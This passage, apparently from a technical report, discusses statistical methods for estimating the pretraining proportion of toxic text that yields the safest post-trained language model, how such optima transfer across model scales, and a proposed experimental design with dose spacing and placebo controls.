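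Pseudo-R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of variation a curve explains. It was between 0.87 and 0.97 even for the Brain-Cousens curves that fit poorly, so Belz and Piepho recommend plotting the curve against the data. The choice of formula also affected whether there seemed to be a low-dose effect. The effect was significant in 22 of the 23 data sets with the Brain-Cousens formula and in 17 with the Cedergreen formula.

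### A flat bottom

Near its minimum, any smooth curve is almost flat. For the quadratic, the extra toxicity from using dose d instead of the best dose d* is

m(d) − m(d*) = γ(d − d*)²

In the example, γ is C/25, or 0.059. Missing the best dose by 3 percentage points raises toxicity by 0.5 points, and missing it by 4 raises it by 0.9. Every dose from 10.3% to 18.5% keeps toxicity within 1 point of its minimum.

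This flatness makes the best dose hard to locate, since small errors in the scores can move the minimum a long way, but it also makes the exact location matter little. If the variation between training runs is 2 points, as in the earlier calculation for these models, each score has a standard error of about 1.64. The lowest toxicity is then 27.2, with a 95% interval from about 25 to 29, which is precise enough to show a large improvement on the clean model's 38.9. But the interval for the best dose, calculated next, covers almost half of the tested range.

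A developer would learn more from a range of nearly equivalent doses than from a single best one. The developer decides how much extra toxicity is too small to matter, then reports all the doses that stay within that margin. The developer can choose among them based on cost, general ability or the model's behaviour before steering.

### Fieller's interval

Fieller's method gives a confidence interval for the minimum of a quadratic by testing each possible dose in turn. If the minimum is at u, the slope B + 2Cu should be zero there. The interval contains every u at which the estimated slope is close enough to zero:

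(B + 2Cu)² ≤ t²s²(1/10 + 2u²/7)

Here s is the standard error of one score, and t is the number of standard errors for the chosen confidence level. The last bracket accounts for the uncertainty in both B and C. The result depends heavily on which source of noise goes into s.

| Source of noise | s | 95% interval for the best dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of prompts only | 0.84 | 13.1% to 16.5% |
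| Prompts and variation between runs | 1.64 | 12.2% to 21.1% |
| Scatter around the fitted curve | 1.34 | 11.1% upwards, with no upper limit |

The last interval is the widest, although its s is not the largest, because t is 4.3 with two degrees of freedom. C is 4.1 standard errors from zero, just short of the 4.3 required for significance. The data are therefore compatible with a curve that has no bend and could keep falling indefinitely. Some statistical software still reports a finite interval because it treats the error in the minimum as if it were normally distributed.

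All three intervals exclude 10%, but they assume that the true curve is quadratic. That assumption can be misleading. If the responses in the invented example (20, 10, 12, 14 and 16) had very little noise, Fieller's method would give a narrow interval around 10.6% that excludes the true best proportion.

### Bootstrapping the training runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and it works with any of these formulas. The units to resample are training runs, for the same reason that toxicologists analyse litters:

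1. At each dose, draw as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average the scores of the drawn runs at each dose.
3. Refit the curve to these averages, and record the dose and height of its lowest point within the tested range.
4. Record separately whether the lowest point was at either end of the range.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded doses is the interval for the best dose.

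The same resamples give a range of nearly equivalent doses that allows for noise. A dose belongs in the range if its fitted toxicity is within the chosen margin of the minimum in, say, 95% of the resamples.

The fourth step matters because a refitted curve may have no dip. The *Cluefish* workflow for gene-activity data uses 5,000 resamples and discards any curve for which it can't compute an estimate or an interval. It can do without some curves because it studies thousands at once. But an experimenter with a single safety curve who discarded the resamples without a dip would be hiding the evidence that there may be no dip.

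The table of DPO results has only one score per dose, which is too few to bootstrap the runs. Bootstrapping would work poorly even with the two separate scores behind each entry. A resample of two runs can only be the first run twice, the second twice, or one of each, and on average this gives half the true variance of the mean. With so few runs, it is better to pool noise estimates across doses or simulate new scores with an assumed noise level.

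Turning points can remain uncertain even with more doses. In *Modeling omics dose-response at the pathway level with DoseRider*, Monfort-Lanzas, Gostner and Hackl (2025) fitted splines to gene activity in breast cancer cells at eight concentrations of bisphenol AF, a chemical related to bisphenol A. For one group of genes, the first dose at which the curve had a peak, a trough or a change in curvature was 0.003 micromolar. The bootstrap interval ran from 0.0006 to 0.01 micromolar, a 17-fold range.

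### Averaging over models

Fieller's interval and an ordinary bootstrap both take the formula as given. Model averaging includes the uncertainty about the formula by fitting several and giving each a weight. A common method uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters. If the noise is known, then apart from a constant that is the same for every model,

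AIC = (sum of squared errors)/s² + 2k

where k is the number of fitted parameters. Each model's weight is proportional to exp(−AIC/2). With s = 1.64, three of the curves compare as follows:

| Curve | Squared errors | k | AIC | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 3.6 | 3 | 7.3 | 48% |
| Opposing effects | 0.1 | 4 | 8.0 | 33% |
| Log-logistic | 3.3 | 4 | 9.2 | 19% |

None of the three curves gets half of the weight, so using only the best one would overstate what the data show. The weighted average of the curves reaches its lowest toxicity, 27.2, at about 13.5% and stays within 1 point of that minimum from roughly 9.5% to 18%. This range is a more defensible answer than 14.4%, and it includes the 10% that worked best with steering. It doesn't account for the noise in each fit, which an experimenter could include by repeating the whole averaging procedure in every bootstrap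 resample.

The weights also depend on the assumed noise. If the experimenter had to estimate the noise from the same five scores, the standard small-sample correction to AIC would require dividing by zero for the quadratic.

Model averaging can produce a dip only if some of the models allow one. EFSA's *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food* averaged over a default set that included the logistic, Weibull, gamma and Hill curves. All of them are monotonic, and an average of rising curves must also rise. Kappenberg and colleagues advise choosing suitable models before the experiment, based on what researchers already know. For harmful training data, the set should include both monotonic and non-monotonic curves.

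### The winning score is too good

Picking the lowest of several noisy scores overstates the benefit, the same selection bias that affects the choice of 10% for steering. Noise can also put the wrong dose first. In the example, 15% beats 10% by 0.57 points. If that were the true difference and the variation between runs were 2 points, repeating the experiment with two runs per dose would put 10% ahead about 40% of the time. If the two doses were equal, the lower of their scores would be about 0.9 points too low on average.

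Fitting a curve reduces this bias because each score has less influence on the minimum, but the fitted minimum still tends to be too low. Trying several formulas and keeping the one with the deepest dip makes the bias worse.

An experimenter with two runs per dose can avoid the bias without training more models. They use the first run at each dose to choose the best dose, then use the second run at that dose to measure safety. They repeat this with the two sets of runs swapped and average the two results. Because each choice uses only half of the data, they will more often pick a dose that isn't the best.

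### When the curve crosses a benchmark twice

Toxicologists usually want to know the dose at which harm begins, rather than the dose at which it is lowest. They choose a small change in the response, called the benchmark response, and use the fitted curve to find the dose that produces it, called the benchmark dose. EFSA's guidance on the *use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* normally bases safety limits on the lower confidence bound of this dose. The aflatoxin assessment used a benchmark response of 10% extra risk and a 90% interval.

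On a U-shaped curve, two doses can produce the same response. In the example, the fitted quadratic crosses a toxicity of 30 at 7.5% and again at 21.3%. Monfort-Lanzas and colleagues handle such curves by taking the lowest dose that reaches the benchmark, here 7.5%. That is sensible for a chemical if any change from the control is a warning sign. But in the example, toxicity falls to an acceptable level at 7.5%, so a developer who stayed below that dose to be safe would get a more toxic model.

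Lagarde and colleagues suggest using only the ascending part of the curve when the response rises and then falls. For a dip, the equivalent quantity is the dose at which the response climbs back to the clean model's level, which hormesis researchers call the limiting dose for stimulation. The fitted quadratic gives 28.8%, but this number comes from assuming symmetry, not from any measurement above 20%. More and colleagues advise caution with benchmark doses on non-monotonic curves in general.

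Nutrition offers a better model for a developer with a maximum acceptable toxicity. Too little of a vitamin causes deficiency and too much is poisonous, so assessors define an acceptable range of intake. With a maximum toxicity of 30, the fitted range for toxic text is 7.5% to 21.3%. To allow for uncertainty, the developer should narrow this range by using the upper confidence bound for the 7.5% limit and the lower confidence bound for the 21.3% limit. The ordinary method would use the lower bound for both, which would extend the range below 7.5%, where toxicity may exceed the maximum.

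## Carrying an optimal proportion from small models to large ones

Suppose a developer finds that 10% toxic text gives the safest final model when training lasts for 20 billion tokens. The developer drew those 2 billion toxic tokens from a corpus of 5 billion. The model it wants to release will train on 2 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many. Several rules for choosing that model's dose seem reasonable.

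| Rule | Toxic tokens in training | Proportion | Passes over the corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the proportion | 200 billion | 10% | 40 |
| Use the corpus four times | 20 billion | 1% | 4 |
| Use the corpus once | 5 billion | 0.25% | 1 |
| Keep the count | 2 billion | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Keeping the same proportion of harmful data in the large run would require a hundred times as many harmful tokens as keeping the same count. The small experiment gives no reason to prefer either rule, because all of its runs were the same length and 10% always meant 2 billion tokens.

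Most rules of this kind are cases of one formula. If the best exposure to toxic text grows as the kth power of training length, and the large run is s times as long as the small one, then

p(large) = p(small) × s^(k − 1)

The best proportion stays the same if k = 1, while the best number of toxic tokens stays the same if k = 0. If k = 0.5, the best proportion in the example falls from 10% to 1%. The developer needs to know k to choose a dose for the large model, and measuring k requires training runs of at least two lengths.

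### Evidence that good mixtures stay good

Nobody seems to have found the best proportion of harmful data at several model sizes, so the evidence comes from ordinary mixtures of sources such as web pages, code and books. Developers often choose these mixtures with proxy models, which are small models trained on a mixture to predict its effect on a larger model. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), relatively few studies have examined when the results transfer to larger models.

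Some results are encouraging. In *Domain2Vec*, Zhang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with a collection of knowledge-rich documents in six evenly spaced proportions from 0% to 100%. They trained models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on each mixture and measured the loss on 20 sets of held-out text. The ranking of the mixtures was almost identical at the two sizes, with a rank correlation of 0.974, where 1 means the same order.

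That is strong evidence that a bad mixture for a small model is also bad for one about 20 times larger, but weaker evidence about the exact optimum. With six mixtures, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation only to 0.943, so if 0.974 is an average over the test sets, the best two mixtures could have changed places in almost half of them. Steps of 20 points would also be too coarse to detect a shift in the optimum from 10% to 5%. The best mixture varied a lot between test sets, which matters more for a developer who has to pick one measure of safety.

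A proxy can also be too small. In *Olmix* (2026), the mixture rankings from models with 30 million parameters had a correlation of 0.896 with those from models with 1 billion, but the correlation was 0.73 for models with 1 million.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, used a model with 8 billion parameters to choose a data mixture for one with 16 billion. They trained a separate copy of the smaller model on each data source, averaged the copies' weights in different proportions, and chose the mixture based on the averaged models' scores. On the larger model, this mixture beat one that the company's data team had tuned by hand. But both models use only 1.4 billion parameters per token, so the increase in scale was smaller than the total parameter counts suggest. The mixture also did well at 16 billion parameters, but the comparison doesn't show that it was the best one at that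 size.

### Why the best mixture can move

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, gave an early argument that the best mixture should change with the length of training. They assume that source i contributes βᵢNᵢ^(−γᵢ) to the loss, where Nᵢ is the number of tokens from that source. A large γᵢ means that the source helps a lot at first and is soon exhausted. At the best mixture, moving one token from any source to another must make no difference, so the derivative

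βᵢγᵢNᵢ^(−γᵢ − 1)

has to be the same for every source. For two sources, this makes N₁ proportional to N₂ raised to the power (1 + γ₂)/(1 + γ₁). If source 2 makes up most of the data, that power is roughly the k in the formula above. The proportions stay fixed only if γ₁ = γ₂. If source 1 runs out of useful information faster, its share shrinks as training gets longer.

For example, with γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.2, k is 0.8, and a source whose best share was 10% at 20 billion tokens should get about 4% at 2 trillion. The result can be used without knowing the exponents. If the best allocation between two sources is 2 billion and 8 billion tokens in one run, and 3 billion and 17 billion in a run twice as long, the amounts grew by factors of 1.5 and 2.125. Applying the same factors again gives 4.5 billion and 36.1 billion, so the first source's share falls from 20% to 15% to 11%.

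Kang and colleagues tested the idea with a 774-million-parameter model. They found one mixture suited to 0.3 billion training tokens and another suited to 1.2 billion, then trained the model on each mixture for both token counts. The table gives perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is split between, so lower is better.

| Mixture | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
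| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Chosen for 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Chosen for 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each mixture performed best at the training length it was chosen for, but by less than half a per cent. Using a mixture chosen for a different length still gave most of the improvement over equal shares. In longer runs, the best shares of Wikipedia and scientific papers fell and those of varied web text rose. Kang and colleagues then extrapolated to 10 billion tokens, where their mixture outperformed the alternatives they tried, though they caution that this doesn't prove it was the best possible.

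Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, include model size as well. In their theory, a model has room for a limited number of skills, and the sources compete for that room. If this were the only effect, the best training mixture would equal the mixture the developer wants the model to do well on, at any size. But a model also learns a skill imperfectly when it has seen few examples, and this noise shrinks faster for some sources than others. The loss on source i is

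Lᵢ = cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ(Dhᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

where xᵢ is the capacity the model devotes to the source, D is the number of training tokens, hᵢ is the source's share, and the other letters are constants. The noise term moves the best mixture towards sources that are harder to learn, by an amount that depends on both model size and D.

An older formula, the additive law, sums separate terms for the mixture, model size and training length. Changing the model size therefore raises or lowers the whole curve of loss against mixture without moving its lowest point. Anyone who fits this formula will conclude that the best mixture is the same at every scale, whatever the data show.

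Dai and Zheng fitted their own formula to models with 200 million parameters and used it to predict the best mixture for models with 700 million. The predicted mixture gave a lower loss than the one that was best for the small models. The same happened when they predicted from 122 million parameters to 1 billion, but in that test their mixture only tied with one from the additive law, which was fitted to runs that included the larger scale. A single mixture can apparently do well across sizes if the data used to choose it include runs on large models.

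Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) took the biggest step in scale in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. They fitted a law to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million are active for each token, and tested it on a model with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion are active. The law predicts that as models grow, the best share of knowledge-rich text rises and the best shares of mathematics and code fall. The mixture chosen using the law scored 0.532 on a weighted average of seven capability tests. A mixture optimised on small models and used unchanged scored lower, at 0.514, but still beat the best of many hand-designed mixtures, which scored 0.496.

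### Repetition mismatch

The optimal proportion shifts much more when data is scarce. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) combined web text with one of two small, high-quality datasets, either 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles (WikiText) or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts. Every run had enough web text to avoid repeating it, but a long run had to repeat the small dataset many times.

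They trained models of five sizes for five different lengths. For each combination, they tried mixtures in steps of 5 percentage points until the loss on held-out text from the small dataset fell and then rose. The table shows the best percentage of WikiText. The last column comes from a different method, explained below.

| Training tokens | 30M | 124M | 345M | 757M | 1.17B | 1.17B, repetition matched |
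| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 234 million | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 5 |
| 468 million | 95 | 75 | 65 | 60 | 70 | 5 |
| 935 million | 90 | 60 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 15 |
| 1.87 billion | 75 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| 3.74 billion | 75 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A developer who tuned the data mix for the largest model on 234 million tokens would choose pure WikiText for the full run, where the best share of WikiText is 15%. The best share also falls with model size, from 75% for the smallest model to 15% for the largest at 3.74 billion tokens. *Domain2Vec* found almost no change in the best share over a similar range of sizes. Repetition may explain the difference, since earlier work found that larger models overfit repeated text more easily.

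These figures also give rough values for k. Training grew 16-fold from the shortest run to the longest. The best exposure to WikiText grew 12-fold in the 30-million-parameter model, which makes k about 0.9, but only 2.4-fold in the 1.17-billion-parameter model, which makes k about 0.3. In the opening example, those values would turn 10% into about 6% and 0.4%, respectively. They come from encyclopedia articles, so they aren't direct evidence about toxic text, but they show that a k measured on one model size can be badly wrong for another.

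The remedy is to make the small run repeat the data as often as the large run will. Suppose the large run has T tokens, a share h of which come from a dataset of n tokens. It makes Th/n passes over that dataset. If the small run uses 1/S of the training tokens and also 1/S of the dataset, the number of passes is

(T/S × h) / (n/S) = Th/n

which is the same. At full length, 15% WikiText means 561 million tokens, or 4.8 passes. In a run one-sixteenth as long, 15% is 35 million tokens, which is less than a third of a pass over all of WikiText but 4.8 passes over a sixteenth of it.

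For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, matching repetition at the shortest length predicted a best share of 5%, when the correct share was 15%. This error of 10 percentage points was much smaller than the 85-point error without matching, but the predicted share was still only a third of the correct one. For harmful data with an optimum near 10%, a 10-point error could mean using none or twice the right amount.

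Zhou and colleagues also fitted a line to the best number of passes at several training lengths and extended it to the full run. Their published errors match those from a line fitted on logarithmic scales, which is the same power law as the formula with k. The next table gives the errors for WikiText in percentage points. The training required is the combined length of one run at each training length, as a share of the full run, and the developer has to repeat it for each mixture.

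| Lengths used | Cost | 30M | 30M, matched | 124M | 124M, matched | 1.17B | 1.17B, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 25 | 55 | 65 | 20 | 85 | 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 6 | 26 | 3 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 44% | 6 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| 4 | 94% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

Differences under 5 points count as ties because the mixtures were spaced 5 points apart. Predictions were better without matching for the smallest model with one or two lengths, for the 124-million-parameter model with two or more, and for the largest with three or four. At 345 million and 757 million parameters, the methods tied on WikiText with two or more lengths. Matching therefore mainly saves money when the developer can afford only one short length. Otherwise, measuring how the optimum moves works about as well or better.

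Matching failed on the smallest model because its best mixture at full length required about 24 passes over WikiText. A sixteenth of WikiText is only 7 million tokens, too few for such a model to learn from, however often it repeats them. A small run can keep the proportion and the number of passes only by using fewer distinct examples. In the opening example, a matched run of 20 billion tokens would use 50 million distinct toxic tokens of the 5 billion available. If the number of distinct examples matters, as the near-constant count in the backdoor experiments suggests it sometimes does, the matched run would also give misleading results.

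With three sources, a single matched length was not enough to find the best mixture. At 124 million parameters, it predicted 75% web text when the best share was 45%. At 757 million parameters, two lengths were enough.

Almost every result comes from a single training run. Zhou and colleagues repeated ten settings with three seeds, and the loss varied by at most 0.0085, so noise can't explain the large shifts. They haven't tested models above 1.17 billion parameters, and they measure only the loss on the small dataset.

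Extrapolating a line also gets riskier the further it extends. The two-length predictions above covered an eightfold increase from the longer of the two runs. Suppose the developer in the opening example runs a second experiment at 40 billion tokens and finds an optimum of 7%. Exposure then grew 1.4-fold when training doubled, and continuing at that rate gives an optimum of 0.9% at 2 trillion tokens. If the true optimum at 40 billion was 6% or 8%, the prediction becomes 0.3% or 2.3%. An error of one percentage point either way in the small run therefore produces a sevenfold range of predictions, and the earlier fits to the Olmo scores couldn't locate the optimum even to within three points.

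### Why safety may transfer worse

These studies all measured loss on held-out text or scores on capability tests, and none measured safety after post-training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that mixtures often fail to transfer between models, training set-ups and test sets. It also suggests that too much narrow or biased text could complicate later safety training, but cites no experiment for this.

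The equations don't carry over to final safety either. In the formula that Kang and colleagues use, more data from any source always lowers the loss, and an optimum exists only because the sources share a fixed budget. Adding toxic text makes the base model more toxic even when the amount of clean text is held constant, as it was in the Olmo experiment. A formula for final safety would need to include that harm and how much of it post-training removes, and nobody has measured how either changes with scale.

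The few direct observations about scale and harmful data don't settle whether an optimal proportion carries over from small models to large ones. The larger image generator responded to unsafe pictures much as the smaller one did, but the comparison covered only two doses. Gemma's curve for answering in German changed shape with a larger dataset, even though the model stayed the same.

The rest is conjecture. The Olmo researchers think toxic text helps because it gives toxicity its own direction, which overlaps less with other features. A larger model has more dimensions, so its features may overlap less even without toxic text. By the formula they used, doubling the dimensions of their toy network to eight would cut the smallest possible overlap among its 12 features from 0.43 to 0.21. If features and dimensions both grew tenfold, to 120 features in 40 dimensions, the minimum would still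 fall to 0.13. If their explanation is right, the benefit of toxic text might shrink in larger models, and the best proportion might fall to zero. But real networks don't reach these minimums, and larger models may also learn finer distinctions that are harder to keep apart.

Larger training sets also contain more toxic text to begin with. If 0.1% of ordinary web text is toxic, a run of 2 trillion tokens already includes 2 billion toxic tokens, the whole dose that the count rule recommends, so the developer would have no reason to add any.

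Differences in post-training probably also make an optimal proportion harder to carry over to larger models. In the Olmo experiment, toxic text helped DPO far more than supervised fine-tuning, so the benefit depends heavily on the method. Developers usually give their largest models longer and more varied post-training than small proxy models receive. The extra training could remove nearly all toxicity whatever the pretraining data, leaving little for toxic text to improve. It could also make better use of what the model learned from toxic text. No experiment has tested which of these happens.

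Finally, a test can stop distinguishing between mixtures as models improve. If a large model gives toxic answers to 0.5% of 3,000 prompts and a different mixture halves that rate, the count falls from 15 to 7 or 8. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the curve would look flat. This has already happened with refusals on one test in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. Very small models, meanwhile, may score well on tests of dangerous advice because they don't know enough to give it.

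Predicting benchmark scores from loss is hard even without these complications. Li, Gu and Zhang needed losses on over 200 sets of text to do it accurately.

### From rats to people

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they use animal studies to set limits for people. A 70-kilogram person weighs 280 times as much as a 250-gram rat. If a rat tolerates 2.5 milligrams of a chemical a day, the person would get 700 milligrams at the same dose per kilogram, but only 2.5 at the same total dose. Keeping the dose per kilogram corresponds to keeping the proportion of harmful data, and keeping the total dose corresponds to keeping the number of harmful examples.

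The US Environmental Protection Agency's default is instead to scale the total dose with body weight to the power of 3/4, because small animals usually process chemicals faster for their weight. That gives about 170 milligrams, or 2.4 milligrams per kilogram compared with the rat's 10. The power plays the same role as k, but toxicologists chose 3/4 because metabolic rate scales roughly that way across many species. There is no comparable evidence for language models, and in the WikiText experiment the power ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9.

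Because any such conversion could be wrong, regulators also divide the dose by uncertainty factors. They traditionally divide by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the test animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram with no observed harm in rats therefore becomes a human limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. An agency that has already scaled the dose by body size often reduces the factor for species differences to about 3.

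Dividing a chemical's dose by 100 protects people only if a lower dose is never more harmful, and on a U-shaped curve it can be. The table applies safety factors to the best dose on the quadratic fitted earlier to the DPO scores.

| Toxic text | Fitted toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| 14.4% (best dose) | 27.2 |
| 7.2% (divided by 2) | 30.3 |
| 1.4% (divided by 10) | 37.1 |
| 0.14% (divided by 100) | 39.2 |
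| 0% | 39.5 |

If the developer's maximum acceptable toxicity is 30, even halving the proportion of toxic text makes the model unacceptable. Dividing it by 100 loses 98% of the benefit. That does prevent an overdose, and at worst, on this curve, it returns the developer to the clean model, whose toxicity is at least easy to measure. But using less toxic text doesn't protect a developer who needs its benefit to meet the limit.

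No single dose can be acceptable under both the proportion rule and the count rule, even if the developer aims for the middle of the acceptable range. On this curve, the highest acceptable dose (21.3%) is less than three times the lowest (7.5%), while the doses given by the two rules differ by a factor of 100. The developer therefore has to find out which rule is more accurate.

### When to carry an optimum upward

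A developer should use the best proportion from small models in a large one only if the small runs show all of the following:

1. **The dip is real at more than one scale.** Unsafe behaviour falls and then rises again at several model sizes and training lengths, by more than the variation between training runs. The models have had the same kind of post-training as the large model will get.
2. **The experiment separates the possible rules.** Model size and training length vary independently, and some of the short runs repeat the harmful data as often as the full run will. Otherwise, a change in the optimum could come from any of them.
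3. **A rule has predicted a result in advance.** The developer fits the rule to the smaller runs, uses it to choose a dose for the largest affordable run, and finds that this dose beats both the clean mixture and the unadjusted proportion.
4. **The remaining uncertainty fits inside the acceptable range.** Every rule that is still consistent with the results gives a dose for the large model that should meet the safety limit. The longer the step to full scale, the harder this is to satisfy.
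5. **The test still works.** At the largest size tried, it can detect differences between doses that are big enough to matter.

Li, Gu and Zhang found that, for a given budget, they made the most accurate predictions by putting most of their runs at the smallest and largest sizes the budget allowed and fewer in between. That allocation would suit the third condition, which depends on the largest runs.

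If any condition fails, the small-scale optimum is only a candidate to test at the next size up. The 10% figure is such a candidate, because the Olmo models it came from were all the same size and trained for similar lengths.

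## Designing a data-mixture experiment

The Olmo results suggest that including some toxic text in pretraining gives a safer final model than including none. But they can't establish that toxicity was responsible, because there were only two runs per dose and no harmless forum text for comparison. The experiment proposed below could. Nobody has run it, but each design choice follows a principle that toxicologists or statisticians already use.

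The experiment starts with a pilot that uses a few runs at each of nine doses to find where the curve might dip and how much results vary between runs. A confirmation stage then trains new models at three of those doses, with enough runs to test the dip, and adds control arms to narrow down its cause.

### The quantity to estimate

Kappenberg and colleagues advise choosing the design to suit the goal of the analysis. Toxicologists rarely do this explicitly. None of the 250 papers the team reviewed gave a statistical reason for its choice of doses.

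The goal here is to estimate

Δ(p) = m(p) − m(0)

where m(p) is the average toxicity, over many training runs, of final models whose pretraining data was a proportion p toxic. A negative Δ means that toxic text made the final model safer. Each part of this needs a definition before training starts:

- The dose is the share of pretraining tokens that come from toxic forum posts. Every model has about a billion parameters and trains on 14 billion tokens.
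- The post-training is DPO, with the same preference data and settings for every model.
- The response is the average toxicity rating of answers to 10,000 fixed Toxigen prompts after DPO.

The experimenter also records toxicity before post-training, refusals of harmful requests, and loss on ordinary text as secondary outcomes. A dip in one of these can't substitute for a dip in the main outcome.

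### Choosing the doses

The pilot uses 0%, 1.25%, 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 14%, 20%, 28% and 40% toxic text. The non-zero doses double at each step up to 10%. Toxicologists often space doses by a constant ratio because equal steps would put nearly all of them at the high end. Above 10%, the ratio drops to about 1.4 because the turn is expected between 12% and 15%, where the curves fitted to the DPO scores had their lowest points. This puts four non-zero doses below the expected turn and four near or above it.

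The low doses follow advice from More and colleagues, who recommend enough well-spaced low doses whenever there is reason to suspect a non-monotonic curve. They consider a control and two doses unsuitable for this purpose. Researchers who favour hormesis agree. *How does hormesis impact biology, toxicology, and medicine?* lists the number of doses, their spacing in the low range and statistical power among the factors that determine whether a study can detect a low-dose benefit.

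The top dose should be well past the expected optimum, because showing a U shape requires evidence that harm rises again at high doses. Li and colleagues included 25% for this reason, but their fine-tuning and DPO results stop at 20%, where the DPO models were still much less toxic than the clean one. At 40%, a 14-billion-token run needs 5.6 billion toxic tokens, about as many as their largest dataset contained.

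### More doses or more runs per dose

With a fixed budget, testing more doses leaves fewer runs for each. The table shows the smallest difference in results between two doses that an experiment with 24 runs, split equally among the doses, would detect 80% of the time. Differences are in units of the standard deviation between runs.

| Doses | Runs per dose | Detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
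| 3 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.8 |

Three doses give the sharpest comparisons but could easily miss a dip that lies between them.

Toxicologists who fit curves tend to prefer more doses. EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* suggests adding doses without adding animals. *Comparative Hazard Identification by a Single Dose Lung Exposure*, a study of nanomaterials in mice, used six groups of three animals instead of three groups of six. *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments* found that curve fitting succeeded more often with many small groups, but warned that a study still needs enough power to detect a response.

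Optimal design theory calculates which doses would estimate a chosen formula most precisely. For the log-logistic curve, it gives four doses with a quarter of the observations at each. This design works well only if the experimenter already knows roughly what the curve looks like. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, calculated that its average efficiency is only 47% over a wide range of wrong guesses, so it needs about twice as many observations as a design made for the true curve. They recommend ten doses: a control, the highest feasible dose, and eight between them, each about 2.7 times the last. The control and the top dose each get about 20% of the observations. This raises the average efficiency to 73%.

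They also warn that their designs fail for non-monotonic curves. Putting 40% of the runs at the two ends would leave few in the middle, where the dip should be. The plan therefore uses their very high top dose but not their allocation of runs across doses.

Theoretically efficient designs may lose their advantage in practice. Cui, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?*, used a first round of experiments on sea urchin embryos to calculate the best doses for later rounds. The resulting estimates were often no better than those from evenly spaced doses, partly because the animals' genetics shifted between rounds. Software updates or a new copy of the data could cause similar shifts between training runs, so this plan includes separate clean models in both stages.

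Using two stages avoids a compromise between fitting a curve and comparing doses. Kappenberg and colleagues recommend fitting a curve once there are more than about five conditions, which suits the pilot. They recommend equal groups for testing differences between particular doses, which suits the confirmation stage. They also suggest making the control group larger than the others, for example by a factor equal to the square root of the number of other conditions. With eight non-zero doses that factor is 2.8, so the pilot has two runs at each non-zero dose and six clean runs, or 22 in total.

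### Control arms

Suppose that the pilot's lowest toxicity is at 10%. The confirmation stage would then include these arms, in billions of tokens:

| Arm | Web text | Forum text | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 14.0 | None | Baseline |
| Toxic | 12.6 | 1.4 toxic | The main effect |
| Placebo | 12.6 | 1.4 non-toxic | Forum style |
| Repeated | 12.6 | 0.35 toxic, seen four times | Repetition |
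| Added | 14.0 | 1.56 toxic | Loss of clean text |
| Longer clean | 15.56 | None | Training length |

A seventh arm has 40% toxic text, to test for the rise.

The most important arm is the placebo, which uses forum text in the same informal register as the toxic posts but without the toxicity. This text can be harmless posts matched to the toxic ones by length and thread, or toxic posts that a language model has rewritten. If models trained on the placebo turn out as safe as those trained on the toxic posts, the benefit comes from forum text in general, and a developer can get it without the toxicity. The experimenter should run the same toxicity classifier over all the training sets, since both the placebo and the web text will contain some toxic passages.

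The toxic, clean and 40% arms form a replace design. If the toxic arm is less safe than the clean arm but the added arm isn't, the loss of web text probably caused the difference. If the added arm is safer than the clean arm but no safer than the longer clean arm, any extra text would have improved safety as much.

At every dose in the main series, training uses each toxic post once, so repetition doesn't rise with the dose. The repeated arm has the same proportion of toxic data and the same total exposure as the main 10% arm, but a quarter as many distinct posts. A different result between these two arms would mean that the proportion isn't an adequate measure of dose.

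Finally, one copy of each base model is post-trained with DPO and another with supervised fine-tuning, which requires no extra pretraining. The two final models share the chance effects of one pretraining run, which makes the comparison between methods more precise but doesn't increase the number of independent runs.

### Mixtures of three or more sources

The placebo adds a third data source, so a single dose axis can no longer describe every mixture. Chen and colleagues treat a mixture as a point on a simplex, the set of all combinations of shares that are at least zero and add up to one. The simplex is a line segment for two sources and a triangle for three, and each corner of the triangle is a mixture drawn entirely from one source.

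Nobody needs a model trained only on forum posts, so the experimenter can study a small triangle near the web-text corner. A standard design uses its corners and the midpoints of its sides:

| Mixture | Web | Toxic forum | Non-toxic forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| C | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| A and B | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| A and C | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B and C | 80% | 10% | 10% |

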